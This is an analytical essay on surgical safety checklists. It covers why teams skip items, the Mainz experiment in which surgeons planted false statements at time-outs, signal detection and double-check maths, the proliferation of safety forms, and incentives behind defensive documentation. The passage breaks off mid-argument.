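Staff sometimes skip questions they have already answered. In Auckland, teams went through the checklist item on the surgeon's availability in only 23% of sign-ins, but the observer found that staff had almost always established it outside the checklist before anaesthesia.

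The Colorado sign-ins are harder to judge. Teams covered the items for fewer than half of the patients, and three hospitals completed this stage in 5% of cases or less. Biffl and colleagues note that anaesthetists often see the patient in a holding area just before the patient is moved to the operating room. They may well have asked about the airway and allergies there, where the nurses would not have heard.

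Repeating a question can also irritate people. When nurses at the Auckland hospital asked anaesthetists about the machine or a difficult airway, they often got an abrupt answer or none. Vogts and colleagues suggest that the questions could imply a lack of skill. The hospital had highly qualified anaesthesia technicians for whom detailed machine checks were routine, and assessing the airway is a basic part of an anaesthetist's work. Curt replies give nurses a good reason to stop asking, which may partly explain the low completion rate.

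Other questions look irrelevant to the operation. Staff who have worked together all week do not need to exchange names. In about a quarter of the Auckland time-outs that counted as including introductions, the person running the checklist just said that everyone knew each other. A surgeon may also see no point in predicting blood loss before a routine hernia repair.

If this explains many omissions, we would expect teams to use the checklist more fully in difficult operations, and some evidence suggests they do. In Geneva, validation at time-out was 29% in the highest-risk operations and 15% in the others, and at sign-out it was 19% and 8%. (These figures exceed the overall rates of full validation, so they presumably use a looser standard.) In Copenhagen, average completion rose by three percentage points for each extra hour of surgery. This effect is small, and long operations differ from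 short ones in ways other than difficulty.

Irrelevance cannot explain every skipped item. Vogts and colleagues excluded items that did not apply to the case, yet found that teams confirmed the scans in only 16% of time-outs and checked the site mark in 33% of sign-ins. Biffl and colleagues suggested that teams skipped items because the case was routine, but they could not test this because they did not record how complex each operation was.

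### Who starts the checklist and who can hold it up

Staff often don't know whose job it is to start the time-out. In Copenhagen, a nurse began it in 22 operations, a gynaecologist in 21 and a nurse anaesthetist in two. Supplementary data from Møller and colleagues show little difference in completion, with teams completing 45% of items when an operating room nurse began and 49% when a gynaecologist did. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

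Leadership may matter more for attention. In Auckland, the team paid more attention when the person running the checklist insisted on it before starting. Hannam and colleagues found better engagement at the hospital where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the leadership than at the one where only nurses led. But teams at the hospital with shared leadership paused for the checklist far less often. They may have been more attentive because leadership was shared, or because only the keener teams did the checklist.

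Rank also affects what a nurse can do about a colleague who won't stop for the checklist. Schwendimann and colleagues cite interviews with staff in English hospitals, in which the most common barrier was active resistance or passive non-compliance, most often from senior surgeons and anaesthetists. Staff interviewed in several countries for *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist* also said hierarchy affected engagement, and thought shared leadership could help.

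*The surgical safety checklist* surveyed 267 gynaecologists, anaesthetists and operating room nurses, asking them to score how well their teams carried out the time-out. Among the nurses, 85% gave less than full marks, compared with 54% of the gynaecologists. The nurses' leading reason was that the surgeon was eager to start. The gynaecologists' leading reasons were that there were too many operations to check and that it was hard to get all three groups to do the checklist properly. These are opinions, and each group may be inclined to blame the others, but surgeons may not notice their own eagerness to start.

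### How much time pressure explains

Staff often give lack of time as a reason. People interviewed in Basel complained about the checklist's length and about "unnecessary and irrelevant topics, if in a hurry". The international interviews also linked pressure from organisational priorities to poorer use of the checklist.

The durations make a simple version of this explanation hard to accept. The median Copenhagen operation took an hour and a half from incision to closure, and the time-out took 42 seconds. Even if covering all eight items had doubled the time-out, the team would have lost less than a minute. Getting everyone to stop at once is probably the larger burden. A surgeon who is ready to cut may have to wait for an anaesthetist to finish with a drip, and the length of the time-out does not include that wait. A surgeon with eight short cases also faces this interruption eight times.

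None of these observers measured time pressure directly, for example by comparing late-running operations with ones on schedule. Comparing emergencies with other operations would also be useful, but Biffl and colleagues had too few emergencies to analyse separately. Time pressure is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is mostly what staff report. The same is true of Vogts and colleagues' suggestion that having many protocols in the operating room causes checklist fatigue.

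### Reasonable and unsafe omissions

Skipping an item seems reasonable if everyone who needs the answer already has it and nothing could have changed since they got it. This is true of introductions in a settled team, and of asking whether the surgeon is available when she is standing at the table. A nurse who skips these items is not being careless, and a hospital that counts them as failures will underrate her work.

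Someone who skips a question because the answer seems obvious is badly placed to know whether a colleague is missing that answer. The allergy question is often still needed because the nurse and the anaesthetist may both know about a penicillin allergy while the surgeon, who might ask for an antibiotic later, does not. The surgical site needs confirming again because the patient may have moved since the team last confirmed the side.

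It is harder to judge whether surgeons should skip the question about expected blood loss. In a routine hernia repair, the surgeon is very likely right that there is nothing to discuss. But Biffl and colleagues had no information on whether anything unexpected happened in the operations they observed, and they argue that the checklist is partly meant to make speaking up a habit. Saying "minimal blood loss" also takes only two seconds. However, the anaesthetists' replies in Auckland suggest that every question staff regard as pointless makes them less patient with the rest of the list.

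Staff blame their colleagues and working conditions as well as the checklist. Those in Basel mentioned colleagues' hubris, poor listening and "lack of self-discipline", along with noise, ringing telephones and late arrivals. In *Obstacles to using the safe surgery checklist*, Palm and Braut (2024) asked frontline staff in Norway to identify hazards in how they used the list. The obstacles concerned its content, where it applied, who was responsible for it and how managers organised safety work. A nurse can do little about most of these in the 42 seconds before an incision, but she can leave a box empty when nobody has answered the question. Observers in Graz twice saw staff tick the box without an answer.

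## Checks that are spoken aloud and still miss the error

A surgical team can say every item of the time-out aloud and still not notice that one of them is wrong. Two senior paediatric surgeons in Mainz, Germany, measured how often this happens by deliberately making false statements to their own teams. Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020), in *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*, report that the teams challenged 65 of the 120 statements, or 54%, although the researchers had expected more than 90%.

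These statements were seeded errors, which someone makes on purpose to test whether a check catches them. The person who makes the error corrects it before it can do harm.

### The Mainz experiment

Surgeons carried out about 1,800 operations on children during the 16-month study. The researchers used random lists to assign an error to 120 of these operations, or one in 15, which they thought was rare enough not to raise suspicion. On the morning of a chosen operation, the surgeon learned which detail to get wrong.

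At the time-out, the surgeon read out the child's details from the consent form and went through allergies and expected difficulties. The planted error had to be plausible. The surgeon might swap right for left, replace the child's name with another common name, invent an allergy or leave out a real one, or give an age up to 50% too high or too low. If the surgeon named the wrong operation, it had to involve the same part of the body, such as moving an undescended testicle into place instead of repairing a groin hernia.

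The anaesthetist spoke after the surgeon, and a medical student noted whether anyone objected to the surgeon's error before both doctors had finished. If nobody did, the surgeon corrected it, as the ethics committee required. In an example from the paper, the surgeon says that a boy has no allergies, and the anaesthetist gives his own report without objecting. The surgeon then claims to have just remembered that the mother mentioned an amoxicillin allergy. The parents had agreed to the study, but at the hospital only the investigators, the head of anaesthesia and the director of operative services knew about it.

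The teams went through every element of the time-out in all 120 operations. An observer counting spoken items would have given them a perfect score, even for the 55 time-outs in which nobody challenged the error.

### Which errors got through

| False detail | Times planted | Times challenged | Share challenged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 30 | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% | 38–88% |
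| Side or site | 15 | 9 | 60% | 32–84% |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Operation | 16 | 7 | 44% | 20–70% |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% | 15–49% |

Teams were clearly better at challenging a wrong sex than a wrong age. The figures for the other four categories are too imprecise to rank because each comes from about 15 attempts.

Teams were barely more likely to challenge major errors than minor ones. The researchers had planned for 60 of each. Teams challenged 32 of the 60 errors of age and sex (53%), which were presumably the minor ones, and 33 of the other 60 (55%). An alert team might reasonably ignore a slightly wrong age, but probably not a wrong operation.

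Anaesthetists made 64% of the challenges, nurses 28%, surgical trainees 6% and medical students 1%. Even so, anaesthetists challenged only about 35% of the 120 errors. They need the child's age, weight and allergies for their own work, and they have a speaking role in the time-out, so they have the information and a chance to use it. Unlike surgical trainees, they also don't work for the surgeon.

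### What silence means

The student recorded whether anyone objected, and nobody asked the staff afterwards what they had noticed. In the 55 cases where nobody objected, some staff may not have been listening or known the right answer, while others may have assumed that the surgeon had misspoken or been afraid to speak up. Tartaglia and Matos (2022) write in *Surgical safety checklist*, a letter about the study, that the team did not notice the remaining errors. The Mainz researchers use similar wording, but their data don't show whether the team noticed.

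The low figures for trainees and students suggest that deference played a part, but they do not prove it, because medical students usually know less about the patient and so are less able to notice an error. Either explanation could also account for why staff rarely challenged a wrong age. They may not have known how old the child was, or they may have thought a difference of a year or two was not worth an interruption.

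An editorial published with the final version of the study in 2021 pointed out biases in both directions. The Mainz teams covered every item, while few hospitals consistently manage 90%. A team is less likely to catch an error in an item that nobody mentions, so other hospitals may miss more. But the surgeon corrected each error before the nurses' part of the time-out and before the closing question whether everyone agreed. A nurse waiting for her turn to speak counted as silent, so the full time-out might have caught more than 54%.

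The editorial called the effect of hierarchy unequivocal, which seems too strong because the study reveals little about what people noticed. Its practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. Training in speaking up usually teaches junior staff to be more assertive, and the editorial argued that senior staff also need to learn to receive a challenge. It described a project on handovers after surgery in which nurses practised insisting on the information they needed and anaesthetists practised responding. Observers saw a fourfold improvement in real handovers, and the improvement lasted at least three years. The project also had support from managers, time off for training and regular feedback, so it's unclear how much the practice in speaking up contributed.

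One of the cases Corbett collected shows how easily people misread silence. A surgeon injected local anaesthetic into the wrong side, reassured because the patient, who was awake but sedated, did not object. The surgeon credited the time-out with exposing the mistake, but gave even more credit to a briefing earlier that day and to an atmosphere in which everyone felt able to speak.

The Mainz result comes from planned operations in one department, where two surgeons feigned the errors. A surgeon who really believes that the hernia is on the left may defend the claim when somebody questions it. A real error may also have reached the consent form or the operating list, so colleagues who check those documents will find no discrepancy. The 54% is best read as the share of spoken slips that a team will challenge when the correct answer is available, not the share of wrong operations that a time-out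 prevents.

Other tests with planted errors give mixed results. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff prepared and gave an opioid. Only 55% spotted a documented allergy, 55% the wrong drug, and 60% a mismatch between the name on the wristband and the record. These rates are close to those in Mainz.

Anaesthetists did much better in a simulation reported in *Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time‐Out Checklist* (Clebone, Duggar and colleagues, 2025). Eleven pairs, each a senior doctor and a trainee, worked through 12 cases, deciding in each whether to numb part of a child's body by injection. Four of the cases included a reason not to, such as a low count of the platelets that help blood to clot. The pairs went ahead anyway in three of 22 such cases before training on a checklist and in none of 22 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.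 These doctors knew they were in a simulation, nobody senior had told them that all was well, and a third of the cases contained a problem.

### When the answer is nearly always yes

That last difference may matter a great deal. If one time-out in 1,000 contains a serious error, a nurse who agrees with everything without listening will be right the other 999 times, and will never embarrass herself by challenging a surgeon who turns out to be correct. In the 120 Mainz time-outs, nobody wrongly "corrected" a true statement, as one would expect if people speak up only when they are sure.

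Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory. It separates a person's sensitivity (d′), which is how well they can tell a target from everything else, from their criterion (c), which is how much evidence they want before they report one. In the standard model, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

- share of targets reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of non-targets reported by mistake = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

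Someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 reports 84% of targets and raises a false alarm in 16% of the other cases. If the criterion rises to 1, false alarms drop to 2%, but the person reports only 50% of targets, even though their eyesight, hearing and knowledge are as good as before.

Laboratory work suggests that rarity has this effect. In the founding experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets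 showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Experts seem to behave the same way in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the routine workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers. The setting changed along with the frequency of cancer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. But for the setting to explain the difference, radiologists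 would have to be more careful in an experiment than with patients they believed were real.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a time-out. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, but the words "left side" are gone in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older vigilance experiments did use brief signals, and those also suggest that people miss rare ones more often. The effect may also be weaker at a time-out than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people at a time-out seldom get immediate feedback. The Mainz study cannot settle the matter because it used only one rate of errors.

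If rarity is part of the problem, planting more errors might make staff more alert. Airports in many countries do something similar, using software that inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. In the United States, screeners whose scores fall too low have to retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T, followed by feedback. In later experiments, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a hospital that planted only wrong names might not get better at catching wrong sides.

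False alarms are another drawback. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more tumours when researchers added fake ones, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. That would be a serious problem in cancer screening, where each false alarm may send a healthy woman for more tests. Operating rooms could tolerate many more false alarms, because a needless question at a time-out takes only a few seconds.

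### Wrong words that nearly fit

Staff at a time-out listen to a sentence and compare it with what they know, so the Moses illusion is probably a closer match for their task than searching a picture. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be faulty. The participants still answered 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence and asked whether the statement was true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%.

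People miss the substitution of Moses for Noah because both are figures from the same part of the Bible. The Mainz errors show a similar pattern. Teams missed nine of 16 false operations, all in the same part of the body as the real one, and 21 of 30 ages that were wrong but plausible. They missed only seven of 30 errors of sex, where a wrong answer is never close to the right one. Other explanations are possible, since everyone could see the child, who was not yet under the drapes. But a listener who expects a sentence to make sense may check only that it does, and not whether it is correct.

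The speaker's rank could strengthen that expectation. The surgeon planned the operation, is holding the consent form, and sounds certain. A nurse who vaguely remembers the other side may stay silent because she thinks her memory is probably wrong, even if she isn't afraid of the surgeon.

### When the second checker already has the answer

Hospitals use second checks for medicines as well as for surgery, and nurses there distinguish two ways of doing them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first one found. In a primed check, she already knows it. The difference affects how much the second nurse can add:

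share of errors caught = p + (1 − p) × q

If two nurses each catch half of all errors and work independently, the second catches half of the errors the first missed, so together they catch 75%. If the second nurse only repeats the first one's conclusion, together they catch only 50%, although the record has two signatures in both cases.

The 75% figure also depends on the two nurses missing errors for unrelated reasons. If a doctor has prescribed a dose for the wrong weight, two nurses who each compare the syringe with the prescription will both find that it matches, even if they check without talking to each other.

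Nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney almost never did the independent double checks that hospital policy required. In 2016, researchers watched 298 of them give 5,140 doses of medicine. The policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses did an independent check for 36 doses (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

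Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing, so an error did not necessarily endanger the child. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, which is compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* sensibly recommends that the second nurse start from the original order, compare it with the prepared dose, and hear the first nurse's result only afterwards. The Sydney study provides almost no evidence on whether such independent checks work, because nearly all the checks in it were primed.

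Voluntary checks looked better. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy made it optional. They made 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the rest. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure and paid more attention to the answer. They were also less likely to be multitasking when they double-checked, and the researchers' adjustments may not have removed all such differences.

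*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes primed checks on English children's wards. One nurse shows a colleague the bottle and states the drug and the volume she wants, and the colleague says yes or no. The researchers called the practice "performative at best". It met the requirement for two nurses to sign, and staff had neither the time nor the people to do more. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the full check for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. She was probably right about that dose, but the same reasoning would also let an error repeat from one shift to the next.

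In Sydney, the double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital. Older evidence that the check is worth this time is weak. A study summarised in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, but its authors doubted that the difference mattered to patients. These rates are hundreds of times lower than Sydney's, most likely because the studies counted errors differently. The article also warns that when two nurses share responsibility for a check, neither may feel fully accountable.

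The Sydney researchers describe one randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which a second nurse did seem to help catch planted errors. Seven of 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, compared with two of 22 pairs told to check singly. Even so, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed them. In some pairs, the second nurse falsely reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

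A time-out is a primed check too if the surgeon reads out the answers and asks whether everyone agrees. Suppose a surgical trainee, an anaesthetist, two nurses and a student are listening. If each of the five independently challenged half of all errors, together they would catch 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). If each challenged only about 14%, they would catch 54%, the rate found in Mainz. Some of the shortfall could come from listeners who relied on the surgeon or on each other, and some from errors that only one or two people knew enough to catch.

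## What happens when checklists multiply

Hospitals require many checks besides surgical checklists. In *Use of standard risk screening and assessment forms to prevent harm*, Redley and Raggatt (2017) collected the standard forms that 11 health services in Victoria, Australia, used to assess older patients for risks such as falls and skin damage. They counted 152 forms with more than 3,700 items, an average of about 14 forms and 340 items per health service. Of these items, 17% appeared on more than one form. A nurse who filled in 340 items at ten seconds each would spend nearly an hour, though no single patient would need all of them.

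Even so, the forms had gaps. They consistently covered skin and mobility, but they covered nutrition, pain and the risks of medicines inconsistently, and seldom covered blood clots or infections from invasive devices. In *From polyformacy to formacology*, an editorial about the study, Allen (2017) calls the spread of such forms "polyformacy". She also notes the study's finding that staff who completed a risk assessment did not necessarily do anything about the risk.

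### Easy to add, hard to remove

Adding a form is an obvious response to an accident. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers checklists in fields such as radiotherapy, accepts an incident as a reason to introduce one but warns against using too many. Inspections also lead to new procedures, such as the briefing in Corbett's case of the wrong skin lesion.

The construction industry has the same problem. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that companies found it easy to add requirements, particularly after an incident, but difficult to remove them. After serious accidents, companies often imposed blanket rules, which crews had to follow even where the risk was absent. One safety coordinator said of an outdated policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

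Incentives probably explain much of why forms accumulate. A manager who adds a form can point to the accident it addresses, but one who removes a form saves each nurse a few minutes, which nobody counts, and may get the blame if a similar accident happens later. Unless a hospital makes removing forms somebody's job, nobody has much reason to do it.

Outside bodies also add requirements. According to Allen, the Victorian services used overlapping forms largely to gain accreditation under national standards. In Britain, according to a lecture published by THIS Institute, the National Health Service (NHS) gathers safety data through inquiries, incident reports, audits and surveys, among other methods, and the total cost is unclear but probably huge.

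Hospitals also write many lists themselves. *Optimizing ward rounds*, a systematic review, found 51 studies of checklists and similar forms for ward rounds, the regular visits in which doctors review their patients. The lists had 6 to 29 items, with a median of 13. Together they contained 169 different items, only 38 of which appeared more than five times.

### How much time the records take

Estimates of the time nurses spend on records vary too widely to give a single figure. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* cites a timed study in Wales that put documentation at 10.6% of nurses' time, but this figure leaves out some record-keeping counted under other headings, such as handover. *Registered Nurses’ Perspectives on Documenting Social Determinants of Health* cites about 19% from a large American study and an average of 5.43 hours a shift from three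 Saudi hospitals. In *Evaluating Nurses’ Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, software logs showed that nurses spent 31% of a 12-hour shift, or about 3.7 hours, in the part of the record where they chart observations and assessments.

Much of this spread comes from the methods. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that software logs, direct observation and nurses' own estimates measure different things. The totals also combine safety checks with notes that nurses need to care for the patient, and many nurses in the software-log study thought the time they spent was appropriate. One-off measurements can't show whether the load has grown.

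Studies of nurses' working time show that documentation takes time they could spend with patients. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts*, a timed study in a teaching hospital, found that direct care took up about a third of nurses' working time. Documentation was the largest part of their other patient-related work on every shift. Switching from paper to computers may not help much. In an American study, nurses spent the same share of their time on documentation with or without electronic records, so the amount of documentation hospitals require may matter more than whether it is on paper or a computer.

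### Safety clutter

Safety researchers call procedures, documents and activities "safety clutter" when people carry them out in the name of safety but they do not make the work safer. Clutter can come from duplication, applying a rule for one hazard to every job, or specifying a task in needless detail. It wastes time and may make staff cynical, so that they comply only superficially.

*Identifying Safety Practices Perceived as Low Value* reports a survey of 1,041 healthcare staff in the United Kingdom and Australia, who named practices they thought did not contribute to safe care. They gave 1,394 responses. Common answers included paperwork, duplication and intentional rounding, in which nurses visit every patient at set intervals to ask standard questions. One recurring explanation was "covering ourselves".

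The survey is good evidence of which practices staff resent but weak evidence of how common that resentment is, because the researchers chose some participants deliberately, recruited others through word of mouth, and asked only about low-value practices. Staff can also be wrong about what is useless, as they were about the trolley checklist that should have revealed the missing pacemaker leads. The researchers recommend evaluating each practice before dropping it, since some may only need better support.

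Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial in which an Australian water project evaluated five of its own safety routines, including "Stop Think Act Review" cards. The trial concluded that the cards wasted time, attention and credibility and that the project should abandon them. It also linked permits to work strongly to clutter, but recommended keeping them and using them with caution. The cards show that a prompt to think can itself become clutter, though a trade magazine's account of one project is a weak basis for generalising.

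### What checklist fatigue would mean

Clutter can waste time even if staff do every check well. According to the checklist-fatigue hypothesis, adding a checklist also causes staff to do the existing ones worse. To test this, researchers have to measure how well staff do the existing checks before and after the hospital adds a checklist, while as little else as possible changes.

Use of a checklist can decline even when a hospital adds no others, so a decline after it adds one is not enough to show that the addition caused fatigue. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* followed one checklist for eight months in 2012. The researchers found a checklist for 89% of operations under general anaesthetic in May, soon after staff training, and for 18% in November. Some sheets may have gone missing, but fading enthusiasm or weak follow-up could explain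 most of the decline.

If fatigue does exist, even a small amount could matter. Suppose a hospital has *n* checks, each of which catches a share *q* of the errors it targets, and that all the targeted errors are equally common and serious. If one more check lowers the share for every check to *q′*, the hospital catches more errors overall only if:

(n + 1) × q′ > n × q

If a hospital has one check that catches half the errors it targets, adding a second does net harm only if the share each check catches falls below 25%. With ten such checks, adding another does net harm if the share falls below about 45.5%. So the more checks a hospital already has, the smaller the loss of attention that would cancel the benefit of another. Real checks differ in importance, and a hospital that weakened its check of the surgical site to add a minor one could do much worse than these figures.

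Many clinicians believe checklist fatigue is real. Grigg's commentary *Smarter clinical checklists* (2015) proposes ways to reduce the burden, such as easier-to-use devices and software that combines incoming patient data, but it does not measure fatigue. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) describes another commentary, in which Stock and Sundt argued that memory lapses contribute to only a small percentage of serious surgical incidents. They wanted hospitals to ask three things before adopting a checklist: whether it covers a routine sequence in which people easily forget a step, is simple and quick, and helps the whole team communicate.

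These are sensible tests of whether a checklist is worth having, and a hospital could apply them without believing in checklist fatigue. Burian, Clebone and colleagues (2018), in *More Than a Tick Box*, also report growing complaints of fatigue, but they point to poor design, inadequate training, duplication with other checks, poor fit with existing work and cultural barriers. Only duplication has much to do with the number of checklists, since a hospital with a single checklist could have all the other problems.

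### Three ways an extra checklist could do damage

An extra checklist could leave staff with less time for each check. Frontline staff told Palm and Braut that a checklist's length can decide whether anyone prioritizes it when time is short. In the ward-round review, none of the studies that looked at the length of rounds found a significant association with using a checklist. But a team that covers 13 more items in the same time may have been covering most of them already, or it may now be giving less attention to something else.

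Duplication could also make each check seem less relevant. A nurse who asks about allergies after two colleagues already have may reasonably expect to learn nothing new. Timm-Holzer and colleagues point out that some repetition is useful because a second person may catch what the first missed, but too much leads people to assume someone else has done the checking. Duplication should mainly weaken checks that overlap, so adding a nutrition form should not affect the surgical site check.

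People who do the same job also differ in how relevant they find checklists. Krombach, Edwards and colleagues surveyed anaesthesia staff at an American university hospital for *Checklists and Other Cognitive Aids For Emergency And Routine Anesthesia Care* (2015) and found that only the very experienced and the very junior appreciated checklists for routine care.

Staff who feel overregulated, or treated like children, may come to resent checklists in general and stop taking any of them seriously, including useful ones that don't duplicate others. In Doximity's *Checklist Fatigue Is Real*, a clinician describes starting to "bristle at the thought of checklists and huddles and time-outs and debriefs". That is one person's experience, and Palm and Braut found staff who wanted checklists for emergency operations, and room to record details such as the time and dose of an antibiotic where the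 form allowed only yes or no. So staff who complain about long checklists may still welcome one they think is missing.

### A direct test in three Swiss hospitals

Timm-Holzer and colleagues tested whether a new briefing would harm the existing time-out. They observed 371 planned operations over nine months before and nine months after surgeons began using the StOP? protocol. At natural breaks in the operation, the surgeon tells the team its current status, the next objectives and any likely problems, then invites questions. The surgeon announces these briefings at the end of the time-out, so staff who were tired of checklists would have known then that more talking was to come.

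After the change, the average share of mandatory items that teams discussed in a time-out rose from 94% to 97%. These figures come from the 356 time-outs whose completeness observers could judge, 154 before the change and 202 after. Adjusted for differences between hospitals, the increase was five percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 8). On five-point scales, the observers' ratings of engagement rose from 3.78 to 4.04, and they rated teams as significantly less rushed, less noisy and in a better mood.

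Completeness rose only slightly, by roughly one extra item in every ten time-outs at two of the hospitals and one in every four at the third. The fact that it didn't fall is more informative, because a score that starts at 94% has much more room to drop than to rise. If the new briefing had made teams careless about the time-out, these observers would probably have seen it.

One hospital was a partial exception. Its ratings for engagement, pace and noise barely changed, but its score for social atmosphere fell from 4.7 to 4.44. The researchers suggest that the first score was unusually high and the second was closer to normal, though they could not rule out other explanations. Some resentment could also explain the drop, but teams there still covered more of the mandatory items than before.

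The study had no comparison group, so another change over those months may have improved the time-outs. The most obvious candidate is training. Surgeons learned the protocol individually and the hospitals ran regular refresher sessions, which may have reminded staff why they talk to each other. The observers did not know the research question, but they knew the new briefing had begun, which could have influenced their ratings of something as subjective as calm.

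The choice of briefing also made fatigue unlikely. It took place during the operation, so it did not compete with the time-out for time. It covered events that staff could not have discussed before the incision, so it did not make the time-out seem redundant. The surgeons, who might have been expected to resent it most, led it. A nurse who has to complete a fifth risk form that repeats questions from the other four is in a very different position. The researchers were right to conclude only that one extra briefing "was not enough to induce a sense of overload".

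The researchers say the improvement occurred because a good briefing directs people's attention to the team. They cite laboratory experiments in which three simple interventions to improve cooperation each also increased cooperative behaviour that nobody had asked for. If the same thing happened here, the content of a new checklist may matter more than the number of checklists a hospital already has. Local habits mattered more than the briefing did. By the researchers' measure, the hospital accounted for about 28% of the variation in the quality of time-outs, and the briefing for about 6%.

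### Other tests and what they leave open

*Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, a later before-and-after study of the same protocol from 2026, supports the idea that the protocol was a useful addition. It reports the effects named in its title, but it is evidence more about the new briefing than about the existing checks.

*Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training* compared surgical teams before and after a programme of teamwork training and Lean, a method of removing wasted effort that comes from manufacturing, with a comparison group. Teams in the programme attempted a time-out in 18 of 21 operations before it and 21 of 24 afterwards, while the comparison group went from 23 of 26 to 23 of 25. There was no visible sign that the programme put teams off the time-out, but with so few operations the results are compatible with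 a fall of 20 percentage points. The programme also made the work easier, which new forms alone would be unlikely to do. Minor disruptions such as distractions fell from about ten an hour to four in the teams with the programme, and rose in the comparison group.

A 2025 study, *Crew resource management and threat and error management improve team communication*, introduced a safety checklist, a team time-out and a communication guideline in an endoscopy unit at the same time. Of the 26 staff who answered a survey, 20 disagreed that the checklist and time-out caused unnecessary delay, and 23 said they would want a checklist used if they were the patient. After ten days, staff completed the checklist an average of 5.4 seconds faster than on the first day. They may have become more fluent or less careful, but the timing alone can't show which.

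On this evidence, it is plausible but not established that having many checklists causes fatigue. The best direct test found the opposite, though under conditions that favoured a good result, and the support for fatigue comes mostly from commentaries and complaints. The evidence is much stronger that hospitals duplicate questions and that staff resent it. It is still unknown whether this resentment makes staff worse at checking which side of the body to operate on.

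A convincing answer would require researchers to add overlapping forms in some operating theatres but not in others, then use seeded errors to see whether teams with the extra forms catch fewer mistakes at the time-out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 50% to 45%, the study would need about 1,560 seeded errors in each group. The Mainz surgeons planted 120 in 16 months, so at their pace one group alone would take about 17 years. In the meantime, a hospital that finds the same question on four forms can save time by removing it from three, as long as it first makes sure that nobody relies on the repetition to catch a colleague's mistake.

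## Records written for auditors, employers and courts

Hospital staff fill in many forms for people who will never treat the patient. New York State asks emergency departments to record whether each admitted patient has a job and how they travel to it. In *Meaningless Use*, Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023) consider this information important for society but of little clinical relevance. A surgical checklist is initially meant to help the team in the room, but once the hospital files it, it also has outside readers, who can seldom tell whether the check took place.

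### The readers of one tick

A nurse at the computer might reach the box for the anaesthetist's concerns while the anaesthetist is adjusting a drip and has said nothing. She can tick it anyway, and the operation will start. If she leaves it empty, somebody may ask her why, and in some hospitals the software stops the team from continuing.

The hospital's quality manager sees only a monthly completion percentage. If it is high, she can turn to other problems. A regulator or health ministry compares the percentage with those of other hospitals and asks about the low ones. An individual box matters again only if the patient comes to harm and sues. Lawyers may then read it years later, when nobody remembers the operation. The reason for defensive documentation is that a tick supports the hospital's claim that the team discussed the anaesthetist's concerns, while an empty box helps the patient's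 lawyer argue that it did not.

All these readers have reason to object to an empty box, but they can object to a false tick only if they know what happened in the room. A nurse who considered only the consequences for herself would tick the box whenever:

chance of exposure × penalty < cost of leaving the box empty

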